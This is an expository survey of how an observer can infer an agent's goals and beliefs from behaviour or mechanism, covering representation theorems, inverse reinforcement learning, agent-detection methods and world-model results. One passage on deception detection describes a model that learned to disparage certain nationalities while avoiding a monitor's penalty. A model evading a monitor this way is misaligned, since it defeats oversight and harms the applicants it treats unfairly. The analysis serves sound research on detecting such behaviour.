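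A fielder might explain his catch by saying, "I saw where it was coming down and ran there because I wanted to catch it." Wanting to catch it is a good explanation because it unifies his running, diving and shouting at a teammate to keep away, and because he would have stopped running if the umpire had stopped the game. The part about seeing where the ball was coming down is probably false as an account of how he got there. He has no special insight into this, and when Nick Reed, McLeod and Dienes questioned people who could catch well, many were wrong about how their own angle of gaze changes. As an idealisation, his remark is harmless for predicting where he ends up, but it doesn't help predict what he would do if the ball changed course.

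### Two reasons for leaving a party

Four tests for a self-explanation follow from these arguments. The explanation should predict new cases, still hold under interventions, and distinguish the reason the agent acted on from other possible reasons. More controversially, it should map onto the mechanism that produced the action.

Suppose Nora leaves a party at ten o'clock and says she left because she had an early train to catch. Her friend Sam noticed that Paul, a former colleague Nora can't stand, had arrived at a quarter to ten, and thinks she left to get away from him. Nora did have an early train and did want to avoid Paul, so both explanations fit what she did.

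New cases will help to decide between the two explanations. If Nora's is right, she should also leave other parties early when she has to get up the next day, whether or not Paul is there. If Sam's is right, she should leave a Sunday lunch when Paul arrives, even if she has nothing to do on Monday. If she had also packed her bag before she came out and refused a third glass of wine, her explanation would account for all these different actions, whereas Sam's would account only for her leaving. But predicting new cases is not enough to show that a model explains an action, because a barometer can predict new cases without explaining them.

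An intervention would be better evidence. Suppose the railway company sends her a message as she is putting on her coat, saying that her train is cancelled and the next one leaves at noon. If she takes off her coat and stays, the train made a difference. The message has to change her beliefs about the train and nothing else. If it came from a friend who added that Paul was asking after her, we couldn't tell which piece of news she was responding to.

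The operative reason is harder to pick out because there are more than two possibilities. Either reason might have been enough on its own to make her leave, or she might have left only because she had both. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts.

| Hypothesis | Early train, Paul there | No early train, Paul there | Early train, Paul absent | No early train, Paul absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
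| Only the train mattered | Leaves | Stays | Leaves | Stays |
| Only Paul mattered | Leaves | Leaves | Stays | Stays |
| Either was enough | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Stays |
| It took both | Leaves | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Davidson's problem is that all four hypotheses predict what actually happened and differ only about evenings that did not happen. Even the message about the train would not be enough to decide between them, because Nora would stay if only the train mattered and also if it took both reasons. Telling those two hypotheses apart would require another test, in which Paul leaves and the message isn't sent.

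If either reason was enough on its own, changing just one of them would not change whether she left, and a careless experimenter might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. One of them may still have been the reason she left. Suppose she had ordered a taxi at half past nine, before Paul arrived, and left when it came. Then she left because of the train, although she would have left because of Paul if she had had no train to catch. Finding this out requires looking at the steps between the reason and the action, not just at whether she would have left anyway.

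This is a modest version of the demand for a mechanism. Ordering a taxi is a step anyone at the party could have noticed, and an interpretationist can take it into account. Kaplan and Craver ask for much more of a model in neuroscience. If we asked as much of Nora, her belief about the train would have to correspond to something identifiable in her brain that helped to make her leave. Nobody can yet show this for any ordinary action, so if it were a strict requirement, no one would ever have given a good explanation of why they left a party. It makes more sense to treat a detailed mapping as something that would improve Nora's explanation, and that might be the only way to decide between two explanations when no outside intervention can separate them.

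An explanation can pass the test of intervention and still be wrong, as Davidson's climber illustrates. Suppose Nora had meant to stay until midnight despite her train, but the thought of getting up so early flustered her, and she spilled red wine on her dress and went home to change. If she had heard in time that the train was cancelled, she would not have spilled the wine and would have stayed. The train made a difference, but she did not leave in order to catch it. Speaks mentions the suggestion that, in a simple intentional action, the reason must go on guiding what the person does. Sam can test for this by offering Nora a clean dress. If she was leaving to catch her train, she will still go home.

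## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour alone

Sam could test Nora's explanation only by finding out what she would do on other evenings. Suppose he knew what she would do at any party, with or without a train to catch, whoever turned up and whatever messages she received. Several mathematical results bear on whether he could then work out exactly what she wanted and believed, and most are discouraging.

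### Utilities from preferences

The oldest of these results are representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if to maximise some quantity. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved one about preferences among lotteries, each of which offers various outcomes with stated probabilities. A person must be able to compare any two lotteries. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C, and there must be some mixture of A and C that she likes exactly as much as B. If she prefers A to B, she must also prefer a mixture of A and any third lottery to a mixture of B and that lottery in the same proportions. For anyone who meets these conditions, one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted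 by their probabilities.

To measure the utilities of the woman with the umbrella, we can assign 1 to the best outcome, staying dry with her hands free, and 0 to the worst, getting soaked. Carrying the umbrella falls somewhere in between, and we can find its utility by asking her for the lowest chance of the best outcome, with a soaking as the alternative, that she would accept in exchange for carrying it. If she says 80 per cent, carrying the umbrella has a utility of 0.8. When the chance of rain is *p*, taking the umbrella gives her 0.8 for certain and leaving it gives an expected utility of 1 − *p*. She therefore takes it whenever *p* is above 0.2, which is the one-in-five rule from the first section. The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer scale, but once they are set, her other utilities are fixed too.

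Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the probabilities were given. Savage, who had worked with Friedman on the billiard player, dropped this assumption in 1954. He found conditions under which a person's preferences among acts with uncertain results fix both a utility for each outcome and a probability for each event. An observer could then apparently infer from someone's preferences how likely she thinks each event is, as well as how much she wants each outcome.

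The philosopher Lyle Zynda objected in 2000 that the same preferences can be represented by numbers for beliefs that aren't probabilities. For example, replace each probability *p* with *b* = 9*p* + 1, so that confidence runs from 1 to 10. The woman's confidence that it will rain and her confidence that it won't then add up to 11, which breaks the laws of probability. But if we also change the rule for combining beliefs with desires, putting (*b* − 1) ÷ 9 wherever the old rule had *p*, she makes exactly the same choices as before. Although *b* is only *p* on another scale, her preferences fit both equally well, so they can't show that her real degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

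Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that representation theorems can neither tell us what degrees of belief and utilities are nor show that people ought to maximise expected utility. One difficulty is that real people violate the conditions. In a famous example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a million dollars for certain to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires that

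*u*(1 million) > 0.89 × *u*(1 million) + 0.10 × *u*(5 million),

so 0.11 × *u*(1 million) must be greater than 0.10 × *u*(5 million). The second preference requires the opposite. No utilities fit these people, so the theorem has no bearing on what they want, though they obviously want something. One could simply define beliefs and desires as whatever numbers appear in the representation, but then it would be unclear why anyone should care about them.

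An observer also has to work out the preferences. McGregor and colleagues point out that choices reveal someone's preferences only to an observer who already knows her beliefs, which is the difficulty Dennett raised with the man under the tree. Suppose the woman counts carrying the umbrella as 1 unit of inconvenience. If she thinks the chance of rain is 40 per cent and counts getting wet as 3 units, the expected inconvenience of leaving the umbrella behind is 1.2 units. It is also 1.2 if she thinks the chance is only 10 per cent but counts getting wet as 12. She takes the umbrella in both cases, so an observer cannot tell from that choice whether she thinks rain is fairly likely and hardly minds it, or thinks it unlikely and dreads it. Savage could tell these cases apart only by assuming that she has a huge number of further preferences, including some between acts that nobody could ever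 offer her.

### A goal for every policy

McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour instead of preferences, but they assume the observer knows the system's entire policy, which gives the probability of each possible action after any sequence of inputs. The observer then invents an environment that responds to the system's actions by sending it new inputs. At each step, the environment also produces a signal that indicates whether the system has succeeded. The system never receives this signal, and its supposed goal is to succeed at least once.

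The invented environment represents a state of mind, made up of what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings and what it is supposedly trying to do. It need not resemble the real surroundings. For example, a guard who patrols an empty vault may behave perfectly for an environment in which the vault is full. McGregor and colleagues count an attribution as permissible if the policy is optimal for the invented environment, meaning that no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once.

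This rule excludes very little. In an environment where success never comes, every policy is optimal because they all have the same zero chance of success, so attributing that environment to a system doesn't help predict its behaviour. A more useful attribution would make the system's policy the only optimal one, so that an observer could derive what the system does from its supposed beliefs and goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a policy is uniquely optimal for some environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same action. Even this stricter kind of attribution can therefore fit systems that are not agents in any interesting sense.

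A policy that involves chance can't be uniquely optimal. Suppose a woman tosses a coin one morning to decide whether to take her umbrella. In any environment, her probability of success is the average of her probabilities of success if the coin were sure to land heads and if it were sure to land tails. At least one of these must be as high as the average, so either taking the umbrella or leaving it, without tossing the coin, would be at least as good a policy.

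To prove the other half of the theorem, McGregor and colleagues construct an environment that tests for a given deterministic policy. As long as the system follows the policy, it has a three-in-four chance of success at every step. Once it departs from the policy, it enters what they call the doom environment, where success never comes. The chance that a system following the policy has still not succeeded after *n* steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. A system that departs at the third step has a 1 in 64 chance of never succeeding, and one that departs at the tenth has a chance of about one in a million. Any departure therefore lowers the chance of eventual success, however slightly, which makes the policy uniquely optimal. Any chance of success strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of three in four. If success were certain at the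 first step, the system's later actions would not affect the outcome.

The construction gives a general way to produce explanations like the one Dennett invented for the lectern. The lectern stays put whatever happens, so its policy is deterministic, and there is an environment in which it could achieve its goal only by staying put. There are similar environments for an alarm clock and for the version of Block's table that stores one reply to each remark. None of these attributions can predict the behaviour, because the observer has to know it already to write it into the environment. People sometimes explain their own behaviour this way too, as when they say "I just had to do it", which fits any act and so could not have been used to predict one.

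McGregor and colleagues accept that explanations of this kind will rarely if ever be useful. Their framework shows which attributions are consistent with a policy, but not yet which are better. It also can't distinguish between beliefs that are true in the same circumstances. For example, someone may think that a jar holds seven biscuits without thinking that this number squared is 49. A person who says she took no biscuit "because there were only seven left" tells us which of these thoughts she had, and no policy contains that information.

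They suspect that the way to find better attributions is to take account of a system's limits, and their version of the absent-minded driver puzzle shows why this might help. A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits needs to take the second, but she can't remember whether she has passed any. If she continues at each exit with probability *c*, she takes the second with probability *c*(1 − *c*), which is highest when *c* is one half. A driver with a memory would do far better by passing one exit and taking the next, so an observer who compares the forgetful driver with all possible drivers will find no goal that singles out her erratic driving. But an observer who knows that she has no memory can explain it perfectly, as the uniquely best way for someone like her to reach the second exit.

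### Where the mother thinks her son is

A system's beliefs should change sensibly as it acts and learns. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution is permissible at one moment, an updated version of it is permissible at the next. The update resembles Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising probabilities given new evidence, except that the system must update on not having succeeded yet as well as on what it has done and sensed. This is odd because the system cannot observe whether it has succeeded, and may already have done so.

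In their example, the system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, it moves into environment X, where succeeding again requires action A. If it fails, it moves into environment Y, where success requires action B. It can't tell which environment it is in. Because X is much more likely, a system that only wanted to succeed from now on would choose A. But A leaves the chance of succeeding at least once at 90 per cent, while B raises it to 100 per cent. The best policy for succeeding at least once is therefore to act as if it were certainly in Y.

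People do this without finding it strange. Suppose a mother needs to get a message to her son. She has left a note in his flat, and there is a 90 per cent chance that he went home and read it; otherwise he went to his grandmother's. If she has time for only one phone call, she should ring the grandmother, even though her son is probably at home, because if he is at home he already has the message.

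An observer who sees her make the call could say that she thinks her son is at his grandmother's, and the modified update gives her this belief. McGregor and colleagues describe another permissible attribution, in which success can happen only once. An ordinary Bayesian update then leaves her thinking that he is probably at home, but that nothing she does can help if he is. The two attributions give every possible policy the same chance of success, so nothing about her behaviour could favour one over the other. She would certainly give the second explanation herself, and most listeners would accept it, but they would be assuming that she is sincere and knows what she thinks, which is not part of the formalism.

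### Tea, coffee and habit

McGregor and colleagues let the goal and the environment vary together. Computer scientists usually tackle an easier problem called inverse reinforcement learning, in which they know the environment, at least roughly, and infer only the goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. This function is a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation.

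Researchers have known since the first papers on the subject that more than one set of goals can fit the same behaviour. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the best course of action, so this ambiguity is harmless. Different goals can also lead to the same behaviour in a given place. If a man takes the lift to a rooftop café every day, he may want the coffee or the view. An observer can settle this by watching what he does when the café is closed or the roof is covered in fog. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a further ambiguity that observing someone in more situations need not remove. It arises because people are not perfectly rational, and the observer doesn't know in what ways they fall short.

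Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. A pair fits someone if applying the planner to the reward function gives that person's policy π, or *p*(*R*) = π. Suppose a man in a café must choose between tea and coffee and orders tea. At least three pairs fit his choice.

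| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Chooses the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Orders tea out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea |

The first man likes tea and chooses what he likes. The second dislikes tea and reliably chooses what he dislikes. The third has no preference and chooses tea out of habit. Since habit ignores rewards, any reward values would fit his behaviour equally well, so he might even long for coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an observer knew everything a person would do in every situation, that behaviour would still be compatible with any reward function.

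When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running the planner on the rewards in any pair that fits produces the person's policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But given the policy, a line or two of code is enough to construct the habit, by telling the planner to follow the policy and setting every reward to zero. The habit is therefore about as simple as any explanation that fits. The same is true of a planner that chooses the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, which closely resembles McGregor and colleagues' testing environment. Adding a minus sign to both the planner and the rewards also turns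 any explanation into its opposite and hardly makes it longer.

Simplicity could still favour the right explanation if that explanation were simpler than all of these, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it is more complicated. A reasonable account of what a person wants would have to include the strength of each of his biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A person's policy contains the prices he would pay, but not which differences between them are mistakes and which are matters of taste. A full account must add that information, which makes it longer.

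This last step is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann support it mainly by pointing out that people's judgements of rationality vary so much. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because somebody could design one in which the right explanation is a single character long. But the result about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. It also applies to Dennett's test for real patterns, which is a test of compression, so a short description may show that there is order in the man's behaviour without showing whether he likes tea.

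### "What I really wanted"

An interpretationist can easily dismiss the man who chooses what he dislikes. If wanting something is partly a tendency to bring it about, a man who always acts to get tea doesn't dislike it, and the second row of the table is just a perverse way of describing the first. Armstrong and Mindermann could agree, but they would say that the observer assumed this connection between wanting and acting rather than learning it from the man's behaviour. They call such an assumption normative, and they conclude that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Dennett's rule that an observer should start by assuming perfect rationality is one such assumption.

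Dennett's rule excludes the perverse tea drinker but not less extreme cases. Suppose a man watches television until two every night and says every morning that he really wanted to go to bed early. Perhaps he does want sleep more than television, but plans badly and gives in to whatever is in front of him. Or perhaps he wants television more, plans competently, and says otherwise because he likes to sound sensible. Both accounts fit what he does and what he says. An economist who infers preferences directly from choices would favour the second. Armstrong and Mindermann think this method is often good enough, but point out that someone who fails to reach a goal within his power needn't have wanted to fail.

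If he asks his wife at dinner to hide the remote control, most people would conclude that he does want to go to bed early. They would be assuming that decisions made in advance show what someone wants better than decisions made on the spot. This is sensible, but a cynic who thinks people make resolutions to impress their families could reject the assumption and explain the request using the second account.

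"What I really wanted" is therefore more than a summary of what the man did, because it separates the part of his behaviour that expressed his wishes from the part that went wrong. We cannot make this separation without a normative assumption, however much of his behaviour we observe. Armstrong and Mindermann do not think that we can simply take his word for it either. People's judgements about their own values change with details as slight as the order of the questions. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments about the rational answer to Allais's problem, some of them changed their minds about which answer was rational.

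The man may still be right about himself. If he and his wife make the same assumptions about how people plan, his remark can tell her something true, and she can check it by seeing whether he goes to bed when the remote control is missing. The limitation matters more when somebody has to act for him without sharing those assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does in complete ignorance of the true rewards, some reward function makes the result fall short of the best by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

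### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask a more modest question. They try to calculate how probable it is that a system is an agent, given its behaviour and a stock of possible explanations. A device description says directly how the system responds to its inputs. An agent description says what the system is trying to achieve and derives its behaviour from that. Orseau and colleagues start by giving the two kinds equal odds. If the agent descriptions together give the observed behaviour a probability of *A*, and the device descriptions a probability of *D*, then by Bayes' rule

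P(agent) = *A* ÷ (*A* + *D*).

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from what is in front of it and which way it last moved. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves, so there are 4²⁴, or nearly 3 × 10¹⁴, devices that always make the same move for the same combination. An agent heads for one of the four balloons by the shortest route but sometimes makes mistakes. The table shows the odds calculated from their results.

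| What the triangle does | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to one |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The third result is surprising because the triangle wasted thirty steps, but even a poor performance can be strong evidence of a goal if the goal is difficult enough. The balloon was hard to reach, and a system that only reacted to the nearest wall would probably not have reached it.

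In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to a different one. Assuming that agents never change their goals, the calculation strongly favoured the device description. Once Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent description was favoured just as strongly for the same movements.

Orseau and colleagues also had the triangle turn whenever it came to a wall. They think a simple rule for turning describes this better than a desire to avoid walls, and their calculation favours a device. However, avoiding walls was not one of the four goals on their list, so no agent description had much chance of being favoured. McGregor and colleagues doubt the method because of this dependence on a list. They proved that every deterministic system is uniquely optimal for some goal, so if the list were long enough, every such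 device would have a counterpart among the agents. They therefore question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems even in principle.

Orseau and colleagues can partly answer this. They agree that every physical system can be described either as an agent with goals or as a mechanism, and ask only how much sense each description makes. They suggest giving each possible goal less weight the longer it takes to state, so a contrived goal that spells out the whole policy would get almost no weight. The network that proposes moves in DeepMind's go program AlphaGo can be described very briefly as wanting to win at go, whereas a mechanical description of it consists mostly of a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

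The weights don't fully determine whether a system counts as an agent, because a device description may itself contain a planning program. Any agent can then be described as a device with a planner and a goal inside it. This description is longer only by the length of the planner, so the advantage of calling the system an agent can never exceed a fixed limit, however long one watches it. Orseau and colleagues consider counting the device's computing time as well, but this risks making everything look like an agent, so they suggest penalising goals more heavily to compensate. The answer therefore depends partly on how the observer sets up the comparison, and they accept that their probability is subjective. Dennett wanted the answer to depend less on the observer, because he thought it intolerable that a thermostat might be a believer for one observer and not for another.

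The method is still useful for deciding between a purpose and a habit when both are simple to state. Suppose a man says he walks home past the bakery because he likes the smell, and a friend thinks he just turns left at the church every evening without noticing. If roadworks close the street, taking a detour to reach the bakery would strongly support his explanation, while turning left as usual and ending up at a fence would strongly support his friend's.

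### When both goals and beliefs are unknown

The man's friend can at least assume that people like the smell of bread. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two often lets an observer infer the third. People who study animals usually have a fair idea of what the animals want, such as food, safety or a mate, so they can infer beliefs from actions.

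Even when an animal's goal is clear, its beliefs can be hard to infer from its behaviour. A dog whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then plays when its owner lets it out. It clearly wanted to play, but it may have meant to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door open. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it probably has no view about what the owner believes.

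Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't know which drives, if any, to attribute to language models. They have to infer both goals and beliefs from actions, which leaves the attribution "very underdetermined". Two features of conversation make this worse. When we doubt what a person says, the best evidence is usually something she does that contradicts it, but a model that only converses can only produce more words. And a researcher who changes the model's situation to test what it believes may change the belief itself, or prompt the model to play a role. Smith and colleagues expect models that use software tools to provide better evidence, because those models can act in ways that contradict what they have said.

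Smith and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The researchers rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't penalise. It may have been trying to hide what it was doing, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but the summaries alone don't show which it was.

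## Inferring goals and beliefs when the mechanism is known

Researchers who have a model like the loan summariser on their own computers can look inside it, or change its situation and see how it responds, as well as read its output. Several formal results show how much they can determine from this extra evidence.

### A counter that might have beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, consider an observer who knows exactly how a machine works and wants to treat its internal states as beliefs. The observer has to supply a model and an interpretation map. The model describes a hidden variable, which the machine doesn't observe directly, and how that variable produces the machine's inputs. The interpretation map assigns each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden variable, which is the belief the observer attributes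 to the machine in that state.

The beliefs must also change as Bayes' rule requires. If an input moves the machine from state A to state B, the distribution assigned to B must be the one a perfect Bayesian would reach by updating A's distribution on that input.

One of their examples is a machine that counts two kinds of input. Suppose the inputs are tosses of a coin, and the machine has counted *h* heads and *t* tails. Let *x* be the coin's unknown chance of landing heads. An observer can assign to each state a distribution called Beta(*h* + 1, *t* + 1), which gives every possible *x* a weight proportional to

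*x*ʰ(1 − *x*)ᵗ.

Before any tosses, all values of *x* have equal weight, which is a uniform prior. After a head, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by *x*, which gives *x*ʰ⁺¹(1 − *x*)ᵗ. These are the weights that the map assigns to the state with one more head. The same holds for tails, so the interpretation is consistent.

But Beta(*h* + 5, *t* + 5) works just as well. Its weights are proportional to *x*ʰ⁺⁴(1 − *x*)ᵗ⁺⁴, and a head again multiplies them by *x*. On this interpretation, the machine starts out expecting a roughly fair coin, as if it had already seen four heads and four tails. So we can infer from the machine's workings how its beliefs change, but not what it believed at the start.

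They don't determine what the beliefs are about either. Virgo and colleagues describe another machine that records only the difference between the two counts. An observer can interpret it as inferring which of two coins is being tossed, one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time or one that lands tails 75 per cent. Each extra head multiplies the odds on the first coin by three. The difference can be calculated from the two counts, so this interpretation also fits a machine that keeps both. The table shows the chance of heads on the next toss that the same machine assigns under each interpretation.

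| Tosses so far | No opinion at the start | Expects a roughly fair coin | Choosing between two coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 heads | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 70 heads, 30 tails | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 102 heads, 100 tails | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The first two columns converge with more tosses, but the third is still far from both in the last row. An observer could inspect every part of the machine and find no reason to prefer one column over the others.

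The mechanism does rule out some interpretations. Suppose the counter for heads goes back to zero after 99. After one more head, a machine that was nearly certain about the coin would then believe it had never seen a head. No Bayesian would update that way, so the Beta interpretations fail. Virgo and colleagues also show that if a finite machine can move from any state to any other after any input, the only consistent interpretations are trivial ones in which its beliefs never change.

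However, Bayes' rule is undefined after an event that was assigned probability zero, because applying it would mean dividing by zero. A machine can therefore do anything after an input it was certain would not occur and still count as consistent. An interpreter can sometimes use this to defend a strange interpretation, by attributing unjustified certainty to the machine.

Consistent beliefs can also be false. The definition covers only the machine, so it is still met if someone connects the counter to a turnstile that people pass through in both directions. The same was true of Dennett's thermostat before he improved it. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that facts outside the machine, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected for, might single out one interpretation.

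### Giving the counter a goal

The counter doesn't do anything with its supposed beliefs. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo add actions and a goal. The observer now also supplies a reward for each action in each state of the hidden world, and in each of its own states the machine must output the best action given the belief assigned to that state. The machine never receives these rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

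The counter's actions may seem to reveal its beliefs. Suppose that after *h* heads and *t* tails it displays (*h* + 1) ÷ (*h* + *t* + 2), which is 0.8 after three heads and no tails. This is the best number to display if the counter starts with no opinion about the coin and its goal is to forecast well, where the penalty is the square of the gap between the displayed number and the result (heads counts as 1 and tails as 0). A machine with the same goal that expected a roughly fair coin would display 0.62, so the display seems to rule out that interpretation.

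But the observer can change the goal as well. Multiply every penalty by

1 ÷ [*x*⁴(1 − *x*)⁴],

where *x* is the coin's true chance of landing heads. This cancels the extra *x*⁴(1 − *x*)⁴ in the weights of a machine that expects a fair coin, so the best number to display is again 0.8, and the two interpretations agree after every other series of tosses too. Such a machine would mind an error about a coin that lands heads nine times in ten about sixty times as much as the same error about a fair coin. This is an odd thing to want, and most people would choose the plainer goal. But they would be choosing it for its simplicity, since the mechanism allows both. The woman who might either expect rain or dread getting wet presented the same difficulty, and opening up the machine has not removed it.

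Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating and perfectly optimal action, which few real systems could manage. They say they chose these conditions for precision rather than realism, and that other choices would define agents differently. Relaxing the conditions would let more systems count as agents, but would also allow more interpretations of each. For example, a device that gives recent coin tosses more weight is making a mistake if it is interpreted as believing that the coin never changes, but it may be updating correctly if it is interpreted as believing that the coin is slowly wearing down on one side.

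### The mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. On this definition, changing a machine's surroundings can show whether it is an agent when inspecting its states does not. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a plug designed for the purpose, but it isn't an agent, because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

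Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy. Three times in four it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. There is cheese in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time, and in the left-hand square the rest of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

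0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. A mouse that wants cheese will therefore go right. So will a mouse with a fixed habit of going right, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them in this cage.

An experimenter can put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, or make the ice slippery enough that the mouse slips three times in four. On that ice, a mouse that wants the cheese on the right should try to go left. The table shows what four different mice would do.

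| Mouse | Original cage | Cheese moved | Ice altered | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Wants to be in the right-hand square | Right | Right | Left | Left |
| Heads for where the cheese usually is, ignoring the ice | Right | Left | Right | Left |
| Always goes right | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Moving the cheese distinguishes a mouse that wants it from one with a fixed habit, but the experimenter has to change the ice to distinguish the first mouse from one that heads towards cheese by reflex. These changes are interventions in Woodward's sense, except that the mouse must have a chance to find out about them. If the experimenter alters the ice for only one trial, even a mouse that wants cheese will go the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine changing the cage for many trials and observing what the mouse does once it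 has learned.

They use a further experiment to distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter gives the mouse cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up. A mouse that cared about its position only because of the cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice, but a mouse that likes the right-hand square will keep responding.

By this definition, a thermostat on its own is not an agent. If somebody replaced the boiler with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the policy stops adapting once training ends. A person can usually adapt when told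 what has changed. A woman who takes her umbrella to keep dry will leave it behind if she hears that it leaks. A language model whose network is fixed can adapt in a similar way if someone tells it in its instructions that a command now has a different effect.

The experiment can decide only among the explanations on the list. If the mouse learns about the ice by slipping, its whole course of learning is part of its policy, so McGregor and colleagues' theorem about contrived goals still applies. A mouse that hated cheese and always chose the worst available option would also behave exactly like the mouse that wants cheese. Kenton and colleagues exclude the cheese-hating mouse by assuming that agents choose what is best for them, which is the sort of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said nobody can avoid. Still, people disagree most often about whether a behaviour is a habit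 or serves a goal, and here an intervention distinguishes the two.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method depends on how the researcher draws the causal model. Kenton and colleagues add a variable for the rule that governs each ordinary variable, such as the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. Their procedure finds an agent only when the model includes these extra variables, although the models with and without them describe essentially the same situation. The method also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas Dennett thought of agency as a matter of degree. The paper instead proposes a continuous measure, based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal.

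### What a capable agent must contain

Kenton and colleagues' mouse has only one goal. An agent that can achieve many different goals in the same surroundings reveals far more about what it has learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that the behaviour of such an agent contains an accurate model of its environment. This world model is an estimate, for each state and action, of the probability of each possible next state.

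They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Somebody gives the agent a goal, which may involve several steps in order or a choice between alternatives. The agent need not be perfect. It only has to succeed at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent would, for all goals of up to *n* steps. If *P* is the true probability of some change, an observer who knows the agent's policy can then estimate *P* with an error of no more than

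√[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. For *P* = 0.7, an agent that matches the best possible agent on goals of up to 100 steps gives an error of at most 0.065. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent gives an error of at most 0.02 if it maintains that rate for goals of 10,001 steps.

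To recover the model, the observer gives the agent a series of either-or goals and asks what it would do. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door, but only some of the time. The observer tells it to press the button ten times and to commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. The robot should choose "more than *r*" when *r* is small and "at most *r*" when *r* is large. If the button works 70 per cent of the time, a perfect robot will switch its choice when *r* reaches 7. The observer can then work out, without pressing the button, that its true success rate is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred presses, the range narrows to between about 0.69 and 0.70.

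Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with twenty states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. But the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

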